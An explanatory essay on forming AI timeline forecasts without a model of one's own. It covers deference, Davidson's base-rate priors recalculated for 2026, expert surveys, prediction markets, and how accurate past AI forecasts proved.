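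This is a good reply as long as the direction is unknown. People who expect AI soon are presumably more likely to take up forecasting it, which would make forecasts too early on average. But the bio anchors forecast now looks too late. Forecasters can at least build a record on nearer-term questions about AI, though doing well on those may not carry over to predicting a date decades away.

Another objection is that even the most detailed model available may be more likely wrong than right. Detail makes a model easier to examine, but not more likely to be true. Suppose a reader vaguely thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, then finds a model that gives 70%. If she thinks the model has a 10% chance of being about right, and keeps her 20% estimate in case it isn't, she should move only to 25%. The previous section described someone who thought the bio anchors model deserved even less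 weight.

How much this matters depends on how well supported her 20% is. If it comes from a few headlines, she has little reason to keep most of her weight on it, and with even odds on the model she would move to 45%. The objection is strongest against copying the output of a single model, such as Cotra's 2020 curve. It is weaker against adopting the forecast of someone who has looked at several models and widened their distribution to allow for all of them being wrong. A reader who then discounts that forecast for model error corrects for it twice.

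Deferring also takes judgment, because people must choose whom to defer to. Elga notes that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust from someone who might be bad at recognising good advisers. The choice should depend on reliability, which is hard to see from outside. Credentials are easy to check but don't guarantee it. It is also tempting to look at the dates first and then find reasons to trust whoever gives the one you like.

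Judging forecasters is easier than forecasting AI. A reader with no technical knowledge can see whether a forecaster defines the milestone, gives probabilities for several dates, and explains past changes of mind. To avoid favouring a forecaster whose dates she likes, she can follow Elga's rule and decide whom to trust before she looks at anyone's dates. Refusing to choose would not free her from deferring, since, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out, everyone already defers on most questions. Someone who never deliberately picks a forecaster will probably absorb the timeline of her friends or her favourite newspaper.

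### Keeping several distributions

Even a careful reader will often find more than one forecaster who deserves deference. If one gives 20% and another 50%, the deference principle would require her to adopt both numbers at once. Roussos admits that no theory of pure deference, including his own, can resolve this kind of disagreement. The reader can merge the forecasts by a formula, as a later section discusses, or keep the whole set.

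Keeping a set means using imprecise probabilities, which the opening section introduced as a committee in one's head. A sensible way to choose the members is to exclude a forecast only when there is a reason to. Someone who wavers between 2040 and 2050 as the median, and can't say why one is better, keeps both. She may still reject 2100 because recent progress looks too fast for it. The resulting set reflects how little she knows, but avoids a completely uninformative range that no evidence can change.

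The drawback appears when she has to decide something. Suppose a writer is choosing between a book that takes five years to have any influence and a shorter project that pays off almost at once. The book would be worth 100 if transformative AI came later than that, and nothing if it came sooner. The shorter project is worth 60 either way. She respects the forecasts of both Ord and Kokotajlo. (Their milestones differ somewhat, which the table ignores.)

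| Starting point | Chance that AI arrives first | Expected value of the book | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's curve | 50% | 50 | Shorter project |
| Ord's distribution | 20% | 80 | Book |
| Equal mixture of the two | 35% | 65 | Book, narrowly |
| Both, kept as a set | 20% to 50% | 50 to 80 | No answer |

The set doesn't settle her choice because the two projects rank differently under its forecasts. She could add a rule, such as choosing the project whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. That favours the shorter project, but it amounts to acting on Kokotajlo's curve alone, so she might as well have adopted that curve. The set is more useful when its forecasts agree. If the shorter project were worth only 40, the book would have the higher expected value under both forecasts, and she could choose it without deciding between them. The set therefore helps her find out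 whether her decision depends on when AI arrives. If it does, she still needs a single distribution or some other way to choose.

### Holding a wide distribution on purpose

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for the single, very wide distribution described in the opening section. His argument from disagreement is close to Elga's. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth, yet in disagreements between equals the other side is closer about half the time. The people who disagree about AI also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

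Published AI timeline forecasts differ widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Individual forecasts also have wide ranges. Ord cites a 2023 collection by Epoch AI in which every forecast of transformative AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years long. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast had an 80% interval stretching from years to centuries. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. It is hard to justify a narrow interval around the latest value of a forecast that can change so much so quickly.

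Some of Ord's readers thought he had given up too early. One argued that he should have narrowed his distribution at least to something like that of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works with Kokotajlo. This complaint is fair when the person choosing a distribution can compare the arguments. Part of the spread in opinion comes from people who have thought little about the question, and a distribution that covers all of them loses some of what the best forecasters know. But someone who can't identify the best forecasters has no way to recover that knowledge, so Ord's advice suits the student better than the specialist.

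Some of the forecast's width may also come from its milestone, transformative AI. Ord's examples include AI that could take over the world if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the speed of technological progress. One commenter thought these could arrive years apart and would have preferred three separate distributions. A ministry planning for unemployment should then use a forecast of unemployment, which might be narrower than Ord's and have a different median.

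Two people can agree that AI timelines are very uncertain and still make different plans. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it will be within five. Taking other people's views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but he doesn't think the difference matters much. He agrees with many of Ord's points, yet still thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival, because their work would have more influence in that case. Ord partly accepts this, since AI safety gets less attention now than it will later. But he guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines was a project that takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time.

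A wide distribution can also favour one choice over another. Ord's gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will take more than five years, which was enough to favour the book in the table. A similarly wide distribution with more weight on the next few years would have favoured the shorter project. Ord's argument supports a wide distribution with a long tail, but it doesn't determine the median. Someone without a model of AI still needs a median, and one way to get it is to copy a published wide distribution, such as Ord's.

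## Building a prior from base rates

Copying a published forecast means trusting its author. The main alternative is to start from how long other ambitious research projects have taken. Tom Davidson tried this in a March 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to AGI in 2021. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

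This person knows less than the student with the doctorate, but she could do the simplest version of Davidson's calculation with pen and paper, without relying on anyone's opinion of neural networks.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that someone who knows nothing else should treat every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise if the observer had seen two extra days at the start, one with a sunrise and one without.

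For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, which made the chance for 2021 1/66. For a longer period, he multiplied the chances of failure in each year:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

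Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length hardly affects the result for 2036, which is still 20% with one-month trials. But the rule's initial optimism inflates that result, because 64 years of failure only partly correct for it.

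Laplace's rule applies the principle of indifference again, this time to the yearly chance of success. It treats past failures as the only reason for doubt, although anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds right away. In the Coefficient Giving report, Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, without considering that most buildings last much longer.

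### A less hopeful starting point

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the forecaster choose how hopeful to be at the start. His rule is:

chance of success in the next trial = v / (v/f + n)

Here f is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and n is the number of failures so far. The remaining input, v, sets how strongly the forecaster holds her initial opinion. Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, because the formula works as if she had already seen v/f imaginary trials, v of them successful. Laplace's rule is the special case where f = 1/2 and v = 1.

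Suppose she starts with f = 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With v = 1, her estimate for the next trial falls to 1/200. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson thought this change was too small, because a century of failure has about a 37% chance at 1% a year and so is somewhat surprising. With v = 0.1, her estimate would fall to 1/600 after just the first 50 failures. He thought this change was far too large, because 50 years of failure is not very surprising. He settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference. Using v = 1 also makes f easy to interpret, because f = 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

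### Reference classes for ambitious technologies

The choice of f matters much more, and Davidson based it on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | Value of f | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
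| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are about ten, few will arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures fell each year | About 1/170 | Least |

The class with the best data was the least relevant, because solving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. The 11 examples in the most relevant class were all successes, so their median of 75 years leaves out every field that failed. Davidson allowed for this selection bias in his cautious figure, which gives AI research a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years.

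He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and considered all the arguments for it fairly weak. He thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. With f = 1/300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 came to about 4%.

Anyone redoing the calculation should take f from the original report. An illustrated summary, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, but that figure appears to be the result of the calculation. Using 4% as f would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 15%.

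### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In a second version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much research AGI would take, and thought each further 1% was about equally likely to be enough. If AI research had grown as fast as American research overall, about 4.3% a year, his answer would have been the same as with calendar years. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which produces trials roughly two and a half times as fast. This doubled the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%.

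In a third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert f into a chance per trial, Davidson had to estimate how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition benchmark 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total research had doubled once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He also tried variants based on the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution. Averaging these approaches gave 15%.

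| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more AI research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are for AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.)

The third version shares inputs with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast. Its estimate for evolution came from that forecast, and its exchange rate seems to rest on the same image-recognition study as her figure for algorithmic progress. Someone who averages Davidson's result with Cotra's curve therefore counts some inputs twice.

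For his final estimate, Davidson gave each version a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability to AGI before 2020. This produced a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. He considered both ends quite extreme, since each requires several inputs to push the estimate in the same direction. According to Epoch AI, his central curve reaches 10% only around 2044, and its median is after 2100.

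Allowing for impossibility also gave him a reason to avoid high values of f. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If she also thinks f is 1/10, 64 years of failure are so surprising that her probability of impossibility rises to 67%. Her probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% she would get with f = 1/100.

### The calculation in December 2026

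Counting both 1956 and 2026, AI research has now had 71 years without AGI. (Davidson's own count leaves out 1956 and would give 70, which makes no difference after rounding.) With Laplace's values, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/(2 + 71), or 1/73. The chance of failure in all ten years to the end of 2036 is:

72/73 × 73/74 × … × 81/82 = 72/82 = 87.8%

With f = 1/300, the chance for 2027 is 1/(300 + 71), or 1/371, and the same steps give:

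370/371 × 371/372 × … × 379/380 = 370/380 = 97.4%

So the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 12% on Laplace's rule and 2.6% on Davidson's best guess for f.

| First-trial probability f | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

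Most of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. With f = 1/300, the recent failures have barely changed the yearly chance, which was already 1/364 at the end of 2020. The median is now 370 years away.

Counting computation gives a very different answer. With f = 1/300 and typical growth in research, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time the total amount of research has doubled about 18 times. At five doublings of computation for each, that is about 90 doublings, or 27 tenfold increases. Davidson started counting from one dollar's worth of computation in 1956, and by GPT-3 in 2020 the largest training run had grown by nearly 18 tenfold increases. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, it has grown by about 3.6 more since then and would grow by another 5.6 by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is roughly:

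5.6 / (27 + 21.3 + 5.6) = 10%

If growth slows to half that rate (on a logarithmic scale), the result is about 5%. The same f can therefore give from under 3% to about 10%, depending on what the forecaster counts. For his central estimate, Davidson assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion by 2036 and that computation would become a hundred times cheaper. At the measured rate, the largest run will reach the size implied by these assumptions in about 2028.

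### Is the chance per trial constant?

All these versions assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called any conclusion from such a model worthless. He argued that attempts at an invention have almost no chance of success until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, and that success then soon becomes nearly inevitable. For example, thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without producing one.

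Another reader replied with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a filament. Edison's team tried thousands of plant materials, each about as likely to work as the last, and could by chance have found carbonised cotton thread much sooner. The critic answered that inventors had been making incandescent lamps for decades before Edison, so a constant chance of success might describe this last stage but not the whole effort.

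The critic's argument about light bulbs is the stronger one, but the objection changes Davidson's numbers less than one might expect. Davidson also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the yearly chance starts near zero and rises. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, so these models move probability from the early years to later ones. With f = 1/300, requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

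These models include no information about how many achievements are missing, only that at least one is. Knowing the number would change the answer a lot. For example, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance by 2036 with one achievement missing, but only 0.8% with three independent ones. A forecaster who knew that one small step remained would give a probability well above 20%. The critic's nearly inevitable stage could be close or far away, and a count of failed years can't show which. Finding out would require a model of how AI develops, which the student doesn't have.

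### When to start counting

The 1956 start date is also debatable. One could start in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, or in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent reasoning with symbols. One could even start in 5000 BC, because people were trying to automate their work long before 1650. With f = 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 4.2% to 4.8%, while starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2%.

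But a year in ancient Egypt brought much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern ones, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 3%. The start date matters little if f is low, because a forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few more years without it. It matters more if f is high. With f = 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 12% to 19%.

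### What the calculation leaves out

A more serious problem is that the calculation ignores what AI systems can do, so it gives the same forecast whether AI can write software or barely play draughts. Davidson deliberately excluded this evidence, along with expert surveys and estimates of the computation AGI needs, because he wanted a prior that forecasters would then update with what they knew. Someone who arrives at 5%, for instance, should then consider whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower probability.

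In 2021 Davidson thought visible progress was a reason to lower the short-term probability of AGI. AI systems were nowhere near human performance at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, so AGI within a few years seemed very unlikely. Ruling it out until the end of 2025 lowered Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. By late 2026 AI systems are no longer far from human performance at scientific research, and visible progress has become the main reason to raise the probability.

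It is hard to say how much higher without a model. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI during the student's five-year doctorate is 5/375, or 1.3%. Toby Ord gives 20% for transformative AI over the same period. Ignoring the difference between the milestones, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18 to move from 1.3% to 20%. Starting from the computation version, which gives about 5% over five years, she would need a ratio between 4 and 5. To estimate the actual ratio, she would have to judge how probable today's AI systems are if AGI is five years away and if it is fifty years away, which takes the expertise she hoped to do without.

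### What base rates are still good for

Base rates remain a good answer to the argument that AI researchers have failed for seventy years and so will probably keep failing for a long time. In the calendar-year version, a forecaster who gives AGI only a 1% chance by 2036 needs an f of about 1/1,000, so she must think that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of taking more than a thousand years. The failures since then provide very little support for her forecast, so she has to defend that starting opinion or point to evidence that the calculation excludes.

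Base rates can also replace a vague hunch. The previous section described a reader who guessed a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, then found a model that gave 70%. Suppose she gives the model a 50% chance of being right and uses a base rate of 3% to 10% in case it's wrong. Her estimate is then roughly 37% to 40%, instead of the 45% she got using her hunch. That is probably somewhat too low, because recent progress in AI is some evidence for AGI by 2036 even if the model is wrong.

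Davidson accepted that base rates are of little use when better evidence is available. For example, nobody needs them to predict when a new iPhone will be released once Apple has announced the date. The evidence about AGI is much less conclusive than that, but there is now so much of it that a forecast that ignores all of it is a poor final answer. The student can work out the base rate herself but can't update it on this evidence, so a published forecast whose author has considered both is a better starting point for her.

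## Which published forecasts exist and how accurate their authors have been

The AI timeline forecasts available in late 2026 give dates from 2027 to the end of the century. Researchers, expert panels, amateur forecasters, modellers and company leaders publish them, and AI systems will produce one on request. Many of these people also predicted how AI would progress in 2025 and 2026, and most of them expected progress to be slower than it was.

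### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

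The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. That date was nearly the same in 2022, at 2059, but moved earlier to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest survey.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, although machines that could do that could presumably do every job. The organisers can't fully explain the gap, but they think differences in definition and wording contribute to it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that wording alone can move an estimate for the same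 milestone by ten to fifteen years. The published curve also depends on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves.

Few respondents have practice at forecasting, and those who replied may be more interested in the question than the 90% who didn't. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. The survey's age is its biggest drawback for someone choosing a forecast today, because the respondents answered before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

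Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a much smaller and more recent survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is far easier to achieve than HLMI, so the two surveys' results differ less than their forecast dates suggest.

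### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI chose them because policymakers would be likely to consult them. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting contests. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

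The panel gets a new survey every month. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, and many explained their answers in writing. For most quantities they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which show how unsure each expert is as well as how much they disagree. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts.

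The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the answers of economists, computer scientists and company staff. The way FRI chose the experts may have biased the results, because people whom policymakers consult have usually built their reputations over many years and may be slow to accept that their field has changed. Answering a long survey every month also encourages haste. Benjamin Todd, a panelist whose own scoring of AI forecasts appears below, describes his answers as rushed.

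### Metaculus, models and company leaders

On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast thousands of questions, and a formula combines their answers into a community prediction, which has the advantage of changing from day to day. However, anyone can join, and people who expect AGI soon may be overrepresented. The rules for resolving a question also matter a great deal, and Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that people constantly game those rules on forecasting sites. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power lay in the 2030s.

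The best-known explicit model of 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It estimates how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to automate coding at a leading company. It then projects when developers will reach that amount, allowing for the help they get from AI. The original version based the required amount on time horizons for software tasks, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human experts.

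In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate coding, or whether any would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. A reader who adopts their forecast is relying on their choice of method as well as their data.

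In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress.

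Leaders of AI companies have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. These leaders are what Ned Hall calls database experts, meaning that they have information others lack. But they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of rapid progress, and they rarely give percentiles or define the milestone precisely.

| Source | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
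|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | Median 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
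| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Company leaders | By late 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026 to 2029 |

Different definitions explain only part of this spread. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

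### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, FRI began the most carefully designed test of long-range AI forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI.

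The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters assigned to what happened in AI. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
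| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 for each of the four outcomes, in favour of the experts' picture of AI. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. The combined ratio is probably closer to 3 than to the 65 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

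The climate questions are another reason not to make too much of the experts' better results on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and again the experts were further off. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

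Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. That is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to one member's forecast.

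### LEAP forecasts against events

The LEAP panelists made their forecasts in 2025 and 2026, when language models were already very capable, but many of them still underestimated how fast progress would be. The best comparison of predictions with events is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Todd, one of the panelists, looked back in October at 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself.

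| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
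| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

The FrontierMath forecast was the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts in the first LEAP surveys expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. A new result nearly overtook the forecast for software tasks while the survey was still open. The record was 1.5 hours when FRI sent out its questions on 20 April, and eighteen days later METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

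Forecasters also didn't foresee how soon AI would solve major open problems. Humans had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. The median respondent to the 2024 ESPAI survey didn't expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

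Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. On the LEAP panel he was more optimistic than most, but he also often underestimated the pace of progress. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year before that. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of about six hours for software tasks by the end of 2026 looks about right, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

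He traces the errors to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the curve such scores usually follow it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and thinks his forecasts have been better since.

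In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18. Todd's assessment is informal, he chose the questions himself, and he had publicly argued for short timelines. However, most of the forecasts were on record beforehand, and he judges his own quite harshly.

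### Forecasters who expected more

The company leaders look worse on the website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. But the unsigned site collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and one of the five came from Geoffrey Hinton, a researcher who doesn't run an AI company. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, so the leaders could have missed these deadlines and still been roughly on track, as Todd says.

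A reader could adjust for this by lengthening the leaders' timelines. If events take one to three times as long as the leaders predict, a January 2025 prediction that AGI was two years away would mean AGI arrives between 2027 and 2031. This assumes that an error measured over months also applies over years, which nobody has tested.

*AI 2027* described a path to superhuman AI in enough detail that its authors could later grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. They had expected progress to be too fast, but most other forecasters had erred by much more in the other direction. Their revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning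 about $65 billion, according to Todd.

Their newer model erred in the opposite direction. In August 2026 its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. After METR's report, they concluded that it already was. An explicit model lets its authors discover such an error quickly, but this case also shows that a detailed model built by well-informed people can prove badly wrong within three months.

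The best evidence that people can forecast AI progress comes from a survey at the end of 2024, in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's results for 2025. Most of them followed AI closely, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the survey's findings.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
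|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a benchmark that many LEAP panelists later misjudged. But these forecasters were looking only one year ahead, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is slightly overstated, since this group of enthusiasts predicted most of the test scores well, though they had more trouble with AI's effects outside the tests.

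### AI systems as forecasters

A person without a model of AI can now ask an AI system for a forecast. Such a system usually combines several language models with software that searches for news and data. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, looks for recent information and has several models make a forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final number. Superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while a forecast from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

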